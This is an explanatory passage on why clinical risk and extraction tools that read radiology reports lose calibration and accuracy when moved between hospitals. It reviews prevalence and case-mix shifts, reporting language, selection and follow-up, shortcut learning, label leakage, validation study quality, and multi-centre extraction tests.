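In *ARMD-Predict*, Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues (2026) tested this correction on models that predict antibiotic resistance from patient records. They trained the models on data from three US academic centres and tested them on a fourth, rotating the centre they left out. In five comparisons, the test centre's resistance rate differed from the training rate by at least three percentage points. The correction reduced calibration error in four of these, and the average across all five fell from 0.061 to 0.037. But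 they used the test centre's actual resistance rate, which a hospital would normally have to estimate.

The correction can also do harm if the outcome is rarer for another reason. Suppose hospital B has less cancer only because it scans more people with tiny nodules. A large, spiky nodule is just as dangerous there as at hospital A, so the original 20% is right. The correction would reduce it to 4.6%, which is below the 10% threshold, and a patient who needs to be seen would be missed. Hospital B can tell which explanation is right only by checking its own patients' outcomes. Of 500 patients with scores near 20%, about 100 would have cancer if only the mix of patients differed, and about 23 if the correction's assumption held. The actual number will often be between the two. The correction would also fail if hospital B found its cancers earlier, because its cancer patients would then have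 less alarming reports and the likelihood ratios from hospital A would be wrong.

Sensitivity and specificity can change too. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of a widely used tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The study covered more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine networked hospitals. The tool performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several conditions and more cancer patients, possibly because sepsis is harder to distinguish in people who are already very ill. A lung cancer tool could similarly perform worse at a cancer centre, where a new nodule may well have spread from a tumour elsewhere.

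Case mix can even outweigh prevalence. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the tool's second version at four health systems, each of which had tuned it on its own past patients (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). They set the threshold at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases. At Michigan, 4.1% of the encounters they analysed involved sepsis and the PPV was 13%. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, only 1.8% did, but the PPV was 20% because specificity was 96%, compared with 83% at Michigan.

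### Why AUROC can stay steady while calibration collapses

AUROC compares one patient who has the outcome with one who does not, so it doesn't depend on how many of each there are. If the patterns within each group are the same at hospitals A and B, AUROC is too. A validation study at hospital B that reported only AUROC would suggest that the tool had transferred perfectly, although its 20% risk scores were more than four times too high. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) shows the same problem in image classifiers. Calibration error generally grew with the gap in prevalence, AUROC did not depend on prevalence, and decision rules tuned on the development data did not transfer to the deployment data.

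AUROC does respond to other shifts, and sometimes rises as a result. Lasko and colleagues point out that a model can do better at a new site if more of the patients there are easy to classify. For example, adding many patients whose reports describe a tiny, calcified, unchanged nodule would raise the lung tool's AUROC without improving the tool's performance on difficult cases.

### How radiologists write

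A model's accuracy can change between hospitals because radiologists can use the same phrase to express different levels of suspicion. *The LELEX initiative to enhance cancer imaging communication* describes an agreed vocabulary for cancer imaging in which "consistent with" means a probability above 90%, "suggestive of" about 75%, "possible" about 50% and "less likely" under 25%. A tool trained where radiologists follow this vocabulary could learn that "suggestive of malignancy" means cancer in about three out of four patients. It would then overestimate risk at a hospital where radiologists write the phrase whenever they cannot rule cancer out.

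Differences in how radiology reports express certainty are common. *Communication in radiology* cites a study in which radiologists and referring physicians agreed poorly on how to rank 15 terms for probability. It also describes how Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center introduced a standard vocabulary over five years, a change that could make a tool trained on earlier reports less accurate at the same hospital. In *Indeterminate CT reporting of adult acute appendicitis*, researchers reclassified reports by their wording, using fixed definitions of certainty and without looking at the scans. The share of indeterminate results fell from 15.5% to 12.0%, so some of the original uncertainty came from the language alone.

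Report layout also affects accuracy. *Multilingual RECIST classification of radiology reports using supervised learning* tested software that sorts cancer patients' reports by how their tumours are responding to treatment, and accuracy fell substantially on reports from other institutions. The study attributes the drop to differences in writing style. It notes that some reports had no conclusion section and that hedged terms such as "metastasensuspekt" (suspicious for metastasis) may have caused the models to make errors. A risk tool that relies mainly on the conclusion section would often lack its main input at a hospital where radiologists often leave that section out.

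Chen, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Self-Harm Prediction Models Struggle to Generalise?*, compared emergency triage notes from two hospitals in the Australian state of Victoria, one in Melbourne and one rural. A model built in Melbourne to detect self-harm was less accurate at the rural hospital. The notes covered largely the same themes, but their wording differed. In Melbourne, 472 single words helped to identify self-harm, compared with 365 at the rural hospital, and only 213 were common to both. Terms about police were more typical of the rural notes, while terms about social stress were more typical of the Melbourne notes. Melbourne had a mental health team in its emergency department, which may explain some of the difference.

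That model relied on word counts. A modern language model may do better because it can match different phrases that mean the same thing, although Chen and colleagues did not test one. It would still have trouble with "suggestive of", because the same phrase is used with different meanings.

### Who is scanned

A tool learns only from the patients that hospitals chose to scan. *Current Practice in the Management of Pulmonary Nodules Detected on Computed Tomography*, a Canadian study of routine practice, found nodules in 8.6% of patients, compared with 24.2% in a large US trial that screened people at high risk. The study attributes the gap to differences in the patients and in the minimum size that counted as a nodule. A tool trained on screening reports would therefore be used in routine care on different kinds of patients and with a different definition of "nodule".

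When reports differ between hospitals, it can be hard to tell whether the cause is the patients or the reporting. *Incidental findings during lung low‐dose computed tomography cancer screening* found that Australian and Canadian sites differed markedly in how often reports mentioned unexpected findings, although all the participants were at high risk of lung cancer. One radiologist wrote all the Canadian reports and several wrote the Australian ones, so reporting habits, as well as differences in health, could explain the gap. Scanners add to the problem because a sharper one can show smaller nodules, which a text tool receives only as a longer list of findings.

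Treatment decisions also affect which patients are in the training data. Hu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Using Natural Language Processing and Machine Learning*, predicted whether lung cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, partly from CT reports. They trained on 794 patients who had surgery in one department in Beijing, and excluded anyone who had received chemotherapy or radiotherapy before surgery. Doctors often give these treatments first when they have already confirmed spread to certain lymph nodes, so the data probably include few patients with obvious spread. If another hospital used the model on every new lung cancer patient, those patients would differ as a group from the ones it was trained on.

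Selection can also create false associations. Suppose a hospital scans people who smoke heavily and people who cough up blood. Nearly all the non-smokers in its archive will have coughed up blood, so smoking will look less dangerous than it is. A tool could learn this pattern, which would not hold at a hospital that scans only people with symptoms.

### Who is diagnosed, and where

The lung cancer tool is trained on recorded diagnoses, which depend on follow-up. Two patients could have the same slow-growing tumour and the same report. If one hospital repeats the scan after six months and finds the cancer, while the other waits 14 months, only the first patient is recorded as having cancer within a year.

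Follow-up of lung nodules varies between hospitals and between doctors. *Adherence to guidelines for incidental pulmonary nodules*, a survey of 32 Nordic hospitals, found that they used different international guidelines and gave different departments the main responsibility for follow-up. In *Application of computer‐aided detection for NCCN‐based follow‐up recommendation in subsolid nodules*, five doctors read the same 60 cases without computer help, and their follow-up recommendations differed in 39% of pairwise comparisons. In the Canadian study of routine practice, only about a third of patients with nodules had follow-up imaging, and those patients had larger nodules on average. If cancers in small nodules go unrecorded for longer, a tool trained on those records will underestimate the risk of small nodules.

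A model's measured accuracy also depends on how the outcome is defined. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry et al., 2026) tested one model on 198,494 encounters using three standard definitions of sepsis and found that its performance varied substantially between them. Two hospitals that define the outcome differently can therefore get different results from equally good tools.

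Diagnoses made elsewhere also distort what a tool learns. Suppose 6% of a hospital's patients develop lung cancer, but a third of those cases are diagnosed at other hospitals and never appear in its records. A tool trained on those records will learn an average risk of 4%. It will still look well calibrated on held-out patients, because their records have the same gaps. If patients who live far away are the most likely to be diagnosed elsewhere, the tool may also learn to associate a comparison with "outside films" with lower risk.

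These gaps could be large. In the archive that Park and colleagues used, 29.9% of patients had only one report in 14 years, and some of them must have fallen ill or moved away. An outside registry can fill such gaps in records of deaths as well as cancers. Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, used one to predict deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital.

### Clues to the site or department

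Shortcut learning occurs when a model relies on a clue that correlates with the outcome in the training data but has little to do with the patient's disease. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A neural network could identify which of the two an image came from more than 99.9% of the time. Ranking images by hospital alone, with every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, gave an AUROC of 0.861 for pneumonia.

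Zech and colleagues then built training sets with the same overall rate of pneumonia but divided the cases differently between the two hospitals. Models trained on sets where one hospital had ten times the rate of the other did better on new images from those two hospitals than models trained on equal rates. The advantage disappeared at the third system, in Indiana. This is strong evidence that the models had used the hospital an image came from to help predict pneumonia.

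Text provides similar clues, such as the templates, section headers, separators and standard phrases that Mu and Chen list. A report might include the name of an oncology clinic or use a layout found only in intensive care. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025) examined models that detect stigmatizing language in medical notes and concluded that they were more likely to use clues to the clinical specialty than to encode race or sex directly.

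Developers can try to remove these clues. *Learning Clinical Representations Under Systematic Distribution Shift* (2026) describes training a model so that its internal data reveal less about which hospital a patient came from. At a hospital left out of training, AUROC rose by 2.3 points and calibration error fell by 29%. However, *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) cites a study in which several leading methods did not improve predictions of death across US hospitals.

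There is also a good argument for keeping some clues. Lasko and colleagues observe that radiologists want to know who ordered a scan and why, so removing this information could make a model less accurate. A sensible test is whether a clue would mean the same thing at other hospitals. Unlike the name of a local template, a referral from an oncologist suggests a real concern about cancer at most hospitals.

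### Feedback after deployment

Once clinicians act on a tool's scores, they change the outcomes that developers will later use to test and retrain it. Suppose a tool correctly predicts a 30% risk of a preventable blood clot for each of 100 patients, and treating them all halves that risk. About 15 patients then have a clot instead of 30, so the tool appears to overestimate risk by a factor of two. If developers retrain it on these records without accounting for the treatment, the new version will predict a 15% risk for similar patients. Clinicians may then stop treating them, and their risk will return to 30%.

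With cancer diagnosis, feedback can make a tool look better than it is. Flagged patients have more tests, so doctors find more of their cancers within the year, including slow-growing ones that would otherwise have been found later. Patients who are not flagged may have fewer tests, so their cancers may take longer to be recorded. A radiologist who sees a high score may also describe a nodule in more worried terms, which raises the patient's next score.

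Existing care can make a model's risk estimates misleading before anyone uses the model. Lasko and colleagues discuss a 1997 model of death from pneumonia in which patients with asthma appeared to be at low risk because doctors were more likely to send them straight to intensive care, so they survived more often. The model estimated risk under usual hospital care, but its users wanted to know who could safely go home. Similarly, a lung tool trained at a hospital with an excellent nodule clinic estimates the chance of diagnosis with that clinic's help.

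A tool's effect on the outcomes it predicts is not always large enough to see. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed in line with past rates after four health systems introduced the new version. But all four had already used the old version, so the study did not compare using the tool with having no tool. Hospitals that monitor a live tool need to record what clinicians did after each score, because they cannot tell from the outcome alone whether the prediction was wrong or the treatment worked.

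### Is one large enterprise diverse enough?

More data from the same health system reduces random error. If a test includes 100 patients with cancer and the tool flags 80 of them, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is roughly 72% to 88%. If it flags 80% of 10,000 such patients, the interval is about 79% to 81%. The narrower interval applies only to that health system, and sensitivity elsewhere could still be 60%.

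Extra training data can also stop helping fairly early. *Deep Learning-Based Natural Language Processing in Radiology* (Olthof, van Ooijen and Cornelissen, 2021) describes models trained to find fractures and lung infiltrates in reports from one Dutch hospital. Their specificity and positive predictive value improved up to about 800 to 1,000 training reports, then levelled off. Predicting a future disease is harder and probably needs far more reports, but a model still cannot learn how radiologists write at one hospital from extra reports written at another.

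Large health systems can argue that their hospitals, from small rural ones to specialist centres, already cover most of the variety a tool will meet. Some evidence supports this. *Automating surgical procedure extraction for society of surgeons adult cardiac surgery registry* describes a model that identifies heart operations from clinical notes. Its developers trained it on one main campus, and it did about as well at other hospitals in the same system without further tuning, even though those hospitals did a different mix of operations and had some surgeons who worked only there. There can also be variety within a single hospital. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* found that 95.1% of clinical variables were associated with sepsis in one hospital's emergency department and only 37.7% in its intensive care unit, but machine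 learning models were fairly stable across its departments.

The surgical result is about extraction, though, where the answer is already in the note. Prediction also depends on referral, follow-up and complete outcomes. The sepsis tool's performance varied across nine networked hospitals, so belonging to one network does not guarantee consistent results. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that models trained on X-rays from hospitals in a single region, where the researchers expected fewer shortcuts, also did well on internal tests and poorly on outside data. According to Lasko and colleagues, adding a second hospital to the training data can restore performance there and still leave it close to chance at a third.

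The number of hospitals in the data matters more than the number of patients when judging whether a tool will stay accurate at a new hospital. An enterprise with ten hospitals and two million reports has at most ten examples of how hospitals differ. It can train the tool on nine hospitals, test it on the tenth, and repeat this for each hospital. If the tool does well every time, that is good evidence that it would work at an eleventh hospital the enterprise might buy. It is weaker evidence for hospitals elsewhere, because the ten may share a report template, a follow-up policy and a record system that lacks the same diagnoses made outside the enterprise. No test within the enterprise can show what happens when those shared features change. An enterprise whose hospitals still have their own radiologists, templates and nodule clinics therefore has a stronger case that its tool will work elsewhere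 than one that has standardised them, even though standardisation may be better for its patients.

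## What retrospective studies inside one health system show

Developers of report-based risk tools usually start with internal validation. Several recent internal validation studies found that radiology reports help predict outcomes. The size of the benefit is often unclear because many test sets are small and recorded outcomes can be unreliable.

### Kidney tumours in Florida

Fan and colleagues wanted to help surgeons avoid operating on harmless kidney tumours. All 967 patients came from University of Florida Health between December 2011 and August 2024, and 712 of them (73.6%) had a tumour recorded as malignant. A language model trained on radiology text converted the kidney section of each patient's latest CT report into numbers. A small neural network then combined these numbers with extracted tumour features and with coded data such as diagnoses, drugs and blood pressure. The team chose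 the test patients at random.

The combined model's AUROC was 0.813, with a standard deviation of 0.008. The team trained five versions of the model on overlapping parts of the training data and tested all five on the same patients, so the standard deviation measures how much the versions differed, not how much the result would change with other patients. The paper gives no confidence intervals, but for a test set of about 142 malignant and 51 benign tumours, a standard formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.75 to 0.87.

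At the chosen threshold, nearly half of the tumours the model called benign were malignant, a practical problem that the AUROC does not reflect. The model caught about 103 of the 142 malignant tumours and correctly cleared about 42 of the 51 benign ones, so of the about 81 tumours it called benign, 39 were malignant. No surgeon could cancel an operation on that basis. Fan and colleagues accept that scores at this level cannot support automated decisions and suggest using them only to inform a clinical team's discussion.

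### Stroke in Xiangyang

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A multimodal deep learning model for predicting early neurological deterioration*, used data from a single Chinese hospital, Xiangyang No.1 People's Hospital. They studied 426 patients with a blocked middle cerebral artery, one of the main vessels supplying the brain, who received medical treatment but no catheter procedure to reopen the artery. The outcome was deterioration within seven days, defined as a rise of at least two points on a standard stroke severity scale or one point on its movement items. It occurred in 162 patients (38%). The test set was a random 30% of the patients, about 128 people.

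| Input | AUROC in training patients | AUROC in test patients |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical data | 0.862 | 0.720 |
| Text | 0.711 | 0.679 |
| Both | 0.877 | 0.771 |

The clinical model's AUROC fell from 0.862 to 0.720, a typical sign of overfitting, which internal tests detect well. Adding text raised the test AUROC by 0.051 to 0.771, but the test set had only about 49 deteriorating patients, so the 95% interval is roughly 0.68 to 0.86.

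Some of the paper's most striking results include the training patients. The model classed patients as high-risk or low-risk, and 64% of the high-risk group deteriorated, compared with 13% of the low-risk group, but the two groups add up to all 426 patients. The AUROCs for deterioration in the first 48 hours (0.842) and later (0.855) probably include training patients too. If both came from the test set, the overall test AUROC should lie between them, but it is much lower.

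Besides radiology reports, the text included symptoms on arrival, heart test results and major treatments. "Walking" and "vision" were among the words that raised the predicted risk most, and they probably describe symptoms more often than scans. The study therefore cannot show how much of the gain came from the radiology reports.

### What the text adds to the rest of the record

Hospitals already hold structured data, such as diagnosis codes, laboratory results and vital signs, so a text model is worth building only if it predicts better than those data alone. Ismukhamedova, Bakanova and colleagues (2026) tested this carefully in *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*. They used MIMIC records of 65,366 intensive care patients at one Boston hospital to predict death in hospital within 30 days from only the information available in the first six hours. In 9,806 randomly chosen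 test patients, structured data alone gave an AUROC of 0.8969, and adding radiology reports gave 0.8971.

Only 19.6% of the patients had a report in time, which could have diluted a real benefit, so the team repeated the comparison in the 1,904 test patients who had one. Adding text raised AUROC by 0.0009, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.49). One of their twelve comparisons, for death within 48 hours, at first favoured adding text on a measure that emphasises PPV. The benefit disappeared when they retrained the models without the patients who had died in the first six hours.

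One likely reason is that the structured model already had 1,587 inputs, including consciousness, breathing and oxygen levels, which may reflect much of what an early scan would reveal. The team also kept only the first few hundred words or word fragments of each patient's reports and did not adapt the language model to the task, so a better text model might still extract useful information.

At the other extreme, the starting model in *AI-driven integration of imaging and radiology language improves stroke mortality prediction* (Alotaibi, Moustafa and Abualloush, 2026) was barely better than chance. It used age, sex, diagnosis codes and length of stay to predict death in hospital for 3,999 stroke admissions in an older set of records from the same Boston hospital, and its AUROC was 0.558. Adding eight findings that software had extracted from head scan reports, such as bleeding and swelling,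 raised the AUROC to 0.616. The paper gives an interval of 0.029 to 0.089 for this gain. But when the team accounted for demographic differences and recalculated the gain on repeatedly resampled patients, the average was −0.002, with an interval from −0.035 to 0.032. There may therefore have been no gain, although the paper's title claims an improvement.

In the lung cancer study, Yang and colleagues made the same comparison in the Boston records and in a much larger set from a health-data platform in Xiamen.

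| Study | Test patients | Structured data alone (AUROC) | With report text (AUROC) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alotaibi and colleagues | 3,999 admissions, in rotation | 0.558 | 0.616 | 0.058 |
| Sun and colleagues | about 128 | 0.720 | 0.771 | 0.051 |
| Yang and colleagues, Boston | 3,094 | 0.743 | 0.845 | 0.102 |
| Fan and colleagues | about 193 | 0.758 | 0.813 | 0.055 |
| Yang and colleagues, Xiamen | 19,371 | 0.873 | 0.912 | 0.039 |
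| Ismukhamedova and colleagues | 9,806 | 0.897 | 0.897 | 0.000 |

The two strongest structured models gained least from adding report text, although the rows are not strictly comparable because the studies predict different outcomes. The lung cancer study is the most useful evidence for this pattern because it used nearly the same method in both places. Reports added far more in Boston, where the structured data predicted cancer poorly. Even there, the gain depends on how developers combine the sources, since the reports alone scored 0.873, higher than the reports and structured data together.

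Wider evidence on clinical text is also mixed. *Use of unstructured text in prognostic clinical prediction models*, a review of 126 studies published between 2005 and early 2021, found that combining text with structured data usually improved performance. In *The added value of text from Dutch general practitioner notes*, the combination was better on average in only two of four prediction tasks. *A real-world feasibility evaluation of LLM-based clinical prediction* reports that adding notes to one model reduced its AUROC from 0.723 to 0.666 at one of two medical centres. A hospital that wants a report-based tool should therefore first build the best model it can without the reports, then measure how much adding them changes performance.

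### Label leakage in practice

Some of the apparent value of report text may come from label leakage. Yang and colleagues checked for this by training two versions of a report-only model on the Boston data, one with the original reports and one with words such as "carcinoma", "metastasis", "chemotherapy" and "lobectomy" (removal of part of a lung) deleted. Deleting these words raised the AUROC from 0.854 to 0.873, whereas it should have lowered it if the model had relied on openly stated diagnoses.

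The paper gives no confidence interval for this difference, which may be due to chance. Another possible explanation is that many of the deleted words came from uninformative phrases such as "no evidence of metastasis", because the team had already excluded patients with earlier lung cancer. The deletions may also have made room for more useful terms, since the model read at most 256 per report.

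This result is reassuring about stated diagnoses but not about the radiologist's suspicions, some of which remained in the edited reports. When Yang and colleagues flagged the 10% of patients with the highest scores, they caught 76% of the cancers diagnosed within one year but only 54% of those diagnosed within six years. We would expect this drop if the reports mostly described cancers that were already visible, but predicting further ahead is also harder in general. A stricter test would exclude cancers diagnosed in the first three months after the scan and measure how far the AUROC fell.

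Document dates can also cause leakage. Ismukhamedova and colleagues found 1,211 intensive care stays with a discharge summary dated within the first six hours, but staff had filed 98.6% of these summaries later. About 35% of these patients died, compared with 12% overall, so a model could have learned to treat an early-dated summary as a sign of death. The team excluded discharge summaries and used only radiology reports that were both dated and filed within the six hours. Developers of other report-based tools need the same check, because a radiologist may sign a report hours after the scan. Developers who rely on the scan time may test a tool on text that did not exist at the time of the prediction.

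Structured data can leak too. Alotaibi and colleagues used total length of stay as a predictor, which is unknown at admission. When Ismukhamedova and colleagues gave their own model this kind of information, its AUROC for death within 48 hours at a Stanford hospital rose from 0.78 to 0.94, because patients who die within two days have short stays. The Xiangyang team filled in missing cholesterol values with the first measurement after treatment, which would not be available on admission.

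### Reading findings and risk categories from reports

Retrospective evidence is stronger for extraction. Rasromani and colleagues extracted the features of pancreatic cysts from reports within one system, NYU Langone Health in New York. A keyword search found 55,552 reports from 2005 to 2024 that mentioned such cysts, and the team sampled 6,469 of them. They used the commercial model GPT-4o to label 6,000 reports, then trained two smaller models on those labels. For the test, two trainees labelled 285 other reports under a radiologist's supervision.

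The team used F1, which combines PPV and sensitivity and has a maximum of 1, to score how well the models sorted cysts into risk categories. The better versions of the two small models scored 0.94 (95% interval 0.90 to 0.98) and 0.95 (0.91 to 0.98). Performance was weakest in the highest-risk category, where errors matter most. The second model's PPV was 0.83 there, compared with 0.99 for low-risk cysts, so about one in six cysts that it put in the highest-risk category belonged elsewhere.

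Three radiologists reviewed 100 of these reports and agreed closely with the models' categories. They saw those categories before giving their own, which may have influenced their answers.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Natural Language Processing Model in Extracting Information*, combined 28 extraction studies covering 51,187 reports. Pooled sensitivity was 91% (95% interval 87% to 93%) and pooled specificity was 96% (93% to 97%). If 20 of every 1,000 reports mention a finding, a tool with this accuracy would flag about 57 of them, but only about 18 of those flags would be correct.

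The pooled figures are probably optimistic, because the meta-analysis used only the best-performing model from each study. They are also a poor guide to how any particular tool will perform, because results varied between studies and chance explained almost none of that variation. Differences in model type, language or number of centres did not explain it either. Tools that extracted information about one part of the body did better than those that covered several.

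Seventeen of the 28 studies used data from a single centre, and only eight included external validation. Pooled AUROC was 0.97 in those eight and 0.98 in the other 20, which was not a statistically significant difference. But the studies tested different tools on different tasks, so the comparison does not show that any one tool keeps its accuracy when used at another centre.

The reference standard, meaning the answers that a study treats as correct, was the weakest part of this research. Twenty studies did not report how well the people who labelled the reports agreed with each other, and two more did not clearly define their reference standard. Without that information, readers cannot tell whether a tool with 95% accuracy is reading reports correctly or copying one labeller's habits. Similarly, the Boston stroke study's AUROC of 0.974 for detecting bleeding measures agreement with the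 team's own keyword rules, not with a human reader.

### How reviewers grade these studies

TRIPOD+AI is a reporting guideline for prediction models, including those that use AI. It lists what authors should disclose, so a study with poor methods can still comply by describing them fully. Reviewers use other checklists to judge whether a study's methods are sound.

TRIPOD-LLM is the version for studies of large language models. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* explains that earlier guidelines do not fully fit these models because the same input can produce different outputs, and because the test data may already be in the vast amounts of public text used to train a model. The risk of such overlap should be smaller for a private hospital archive, but varying outputs affect any tool that generates text. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language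 models in nephrology* applied TRIPOD-LLM to studies of kidney medicine and found that many left out details of their data and of the prompts (the instructions given to the model) that another hospital would need to repeat the test.

PROBAST+AI assesses a study's methods. *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes* describes its 34 questions, 16 about how the developers built the model and 18 about how they tested it. Both sets cover four areas: participants and data sources, predictors, outcome, and analysis. In the version of the rules given in *Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis*, a single "no" or "probably no" puts that whole area at high risk of bias. Reviewers separately judge applicability, which is whether the study's patients, predictors and outcome match the use they have in mind.

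The Florida kidney study is a good example because its authors describe their methods and limitations in unusual detail. A reviewer might answer the main questions like this:

| Area | Main question | What the study did | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Do the patients represent those the tool is for? | Included only patients who later had a second tumour code | Probably no |
| Predictors | Would every input be available at the time of use? | Used reports and results from before the first tumour diagnosis | Probably yes |
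| Outcome | Is the outcome reliable and independent of the inputs? | Relied on diagnosis codes, which may reflect the radiologist's opinion | Probably no |
| Analysis | Was the test large enough and fully separate from training? | Tested on about 51 benign tumours and filled gaps with averages from all patients | No |

The outcome label is the most serious concern. Most of the patients had no operation, so their "benign" or "malignant" label may have come from the same scan report that the model used. Fan and colleagues checked the codes against pathology reports for 89 patients and found that the two agreed every time, but only eight of those patients had benign tumours. Fan and colleagues also left diagnostic words in the scan reports.

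By contrast, the way the team filled in missing laboratory values probably made little difference. They used the average for the whole cohort, which let a small amount of information from the test patients into the training data. Under the strict rule, this minor fault and the doubtful outcome labels both lead to a rating of high risk of bias, so reviewers need to give their reasons as well as the rating. The rating means only that the model's true accuracy could differ from 0.813 by more than chance would explain, not that the model is useless.

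The published measures cover ranking and classification but not calibration, so a surgeon could not assume that about 30 in every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 30% would have the outcome.

### What an internal or temporal test can establish

A large enough internal test can show that a model has learned more than the details of its training patients, and whether the reports help to predict the outcome as that hospital records it. The Boston hospital has good reason not to add early radiology reports to a similar mortality model, because the largest AUROC gain compatible with the intensive care data was only 0.0019.

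None of the prediction studies described here tested its model on a later period at the same institution. They split or rotated their patients without regard to date, so their results describe average performance over the whole period. The Florida team had nearly 13 years of data and could have trained on the earlier years and tested on the most recent ones. This would have shown whether the model still worked in recent years, which the health system would need to know before using it.

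Temporal validation takes time when the outcome is slow to appear. A tool that predicts cancer within a year cannot be fully tested on December's patients until the following December. Temporal validation also provides little evidence of how a tool would perform in other places. *Fine-Tuned Large Language Model for Extracting Pretreatment Pancreatic Cancer* used reports from separate periods at one institution for training and testing, and states that this does not replace testing elsewhere.

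Neither kind of test can detect an error that affects the training and test patients alike, such as missing records of cancers diagnosed elsewhere. If diagnosis codes repeat the radiologist's opinion, a model scores higher for predicting that opinion.

A model can also score well on internal tests by learning local habits. Ismukhamedova and colleagues trained a simple model only on how often staff recorded each measurement in the first six hours. Its AUROC for death within 30 days was 0.79, about the same as that of an established severity score. Staff check unstable patients more often, so the counts are informative, but they also depend on the hospital's routines.

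A health system can correct some of these problems without involving another hospital. It can compare its diagnosis codes with pathology reports, including enough benign cases, and link its patients to a cancer registry if its permissions allow. It can also ask clinicians to review a sample of records without seeing the model's output. These checks would make an internal result much more trustworthy for the system's own patients, but they cannot show whether the tool would improve clinicians' decisions.

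## What tests at other hospitals show

An extraction tool works at a new hospital if it still extracts the right information from the reports. For a prediction tool to work there, the same report must also indicate roughly the same risk, and doctors must find and record the outcome in much the same way. Extraction tools should therefore lose less accuracy than prediction tools when moved between hospitals. Most published tests fit this expectation, but they vary in quality, and some only appear to be external.

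### Extraction at six US centres

At the 2025 meeting of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Mana Moassefi of the Mayo Clinic presented a test of language models at six academic centres. Her team wanted to know whether one prompt would work on reports written in different styles. According to the journal version, *Cross-Institutional Evaluation of Large Language Models for Radiology Diagnosis Extraction* (2025), each centre collected 500 reports, 100 for each of five findings: liver metastases, bleeding around the brain, pneumonia, neck fractures and growth of a glioma, a type of brain tumour. The team sent every centre the same script, which ran a language model on the centre's own computers so the reports could stay in the hospital. The script asked the model for a short answer, such as yes or no, and compared it with a label from local investigators.

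All the centres therefore used the same prompt, but the labels were local. Ridley reports in *LLMs perform well for annotating radiology reports* that the team developed the prompt at the Mayo Clinic, so only the other centres' scores test how well it works elsewhere. Moassefi, Folio and colleagues (2025) gave average accuracies for four centres in an earlier conference abstract, *Evaluating Large Language Models for Multi-Institutional Radiology Report Annotation*.

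| Centre | Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mayo Clinic | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.90 to 0.94 |
| Massachusetts General Hospital | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.93 |
| University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.91 |
| UCSF | GPT-4o | 0.93 |
| UCSF | Llama 3 | 0.84 |
| Emory | Llama 3 70B | 0.66 |

The two outside centres that used the same model as Mayo did about as well. Emory did much worse, with accuracy on individual findings ranging from 0.41 to 0.90. Emory used an older model, but that probably explains only part of the gap, because at UCSF the older generation scored only about 0.07 below the newer one. Emory's reports or labels may also have differed. The scoring script could have contributed too, because it marked long explanations wrong even when their content was right. A small model at Mayo scored 0.04 on one finding, far below what guessing would usually achieve,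 which suggests a problem with the format of its answers.

The journal abstract describes high consistency across sites, but the specific evidence it gives is comparable performance at Mayo and two other centres. Averages can also hide poor accuracy on individual findings. At Massachusetts General, a simpler variant of the set-up lowered average accuracy only from 0.93 to 0.91, but the lowest accuracy for any finding fell from 0.82 to 0.66. With 100 reports per finding at each centre, even a score of 95% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 89% to 98%.

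Klenske reports in the RSNA meeting's daily bulletin that the models did better on well-structured reports and had more trouble with pneumonia, which radiologists often describe ambiguously. A tool that performs well on neck fractures may therefore do worse on a finding that radiologists hedge about, such as a possibly malignant nodule.

### Report errors in Kunming and lung clots in the US

A larger study tested whether a language model can find mistakes within a report, such as "left" for "right" or an impression that contradicts the findings. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, compared five models on 10,000 reports from a hospital in Kunming, China. They ran the best, Qwen3, on all 95,582 of that hospital's reports and then on 44,839 from a second hospital.

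Balanced accuracy, the average share of correct answers across the categories, fell from 0.98 at the first hospital to 0.94 at the second (95% interval 0.92 to 0.95), so the average error rate rose from 2% to 6%. This measure gives each rare type of mistake as much weight as the large group of error-free reports. Ordinary accuracy was close to 1.00 at both hospitals, but 95.4% of the first hospital's reports contained no mistake, so a program that never flagged anything would also have scored 95% there. At the second hospital, the model did best on chest reports (F1 0.97) and worst on spine reports (0.84). Wang and colleagues attribute the difficulty with spine reports to complex descriptions and the many synonyms for degenerative changes.

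The same two senior radiologists labelled the reports from both hospitals, using the same categories, so a difference in labelling habits is unlikely to explain the fall in accuracy. This also makes the test easier than one in which the second hospital applies its own standards. Both hospitals belong to Kunming Medical University, so their radiologists may write more similar reports than radiologists at unrelated hospitals would.

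Extraction worked across many US health systems before the current generation of language models. Wismüller, DSouza and colleagues (2022), in *Early-stage COVID-19 pandemic observations on pulmonary embolism*, used software to count reports of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung. Their data came from 13 health systems, and they tailored the search terms for finding the right scans to each system. They checked the software's reading at 12 of them. The thirteenth shared a radiology department and report templates with another participant, so checking it would have added little.

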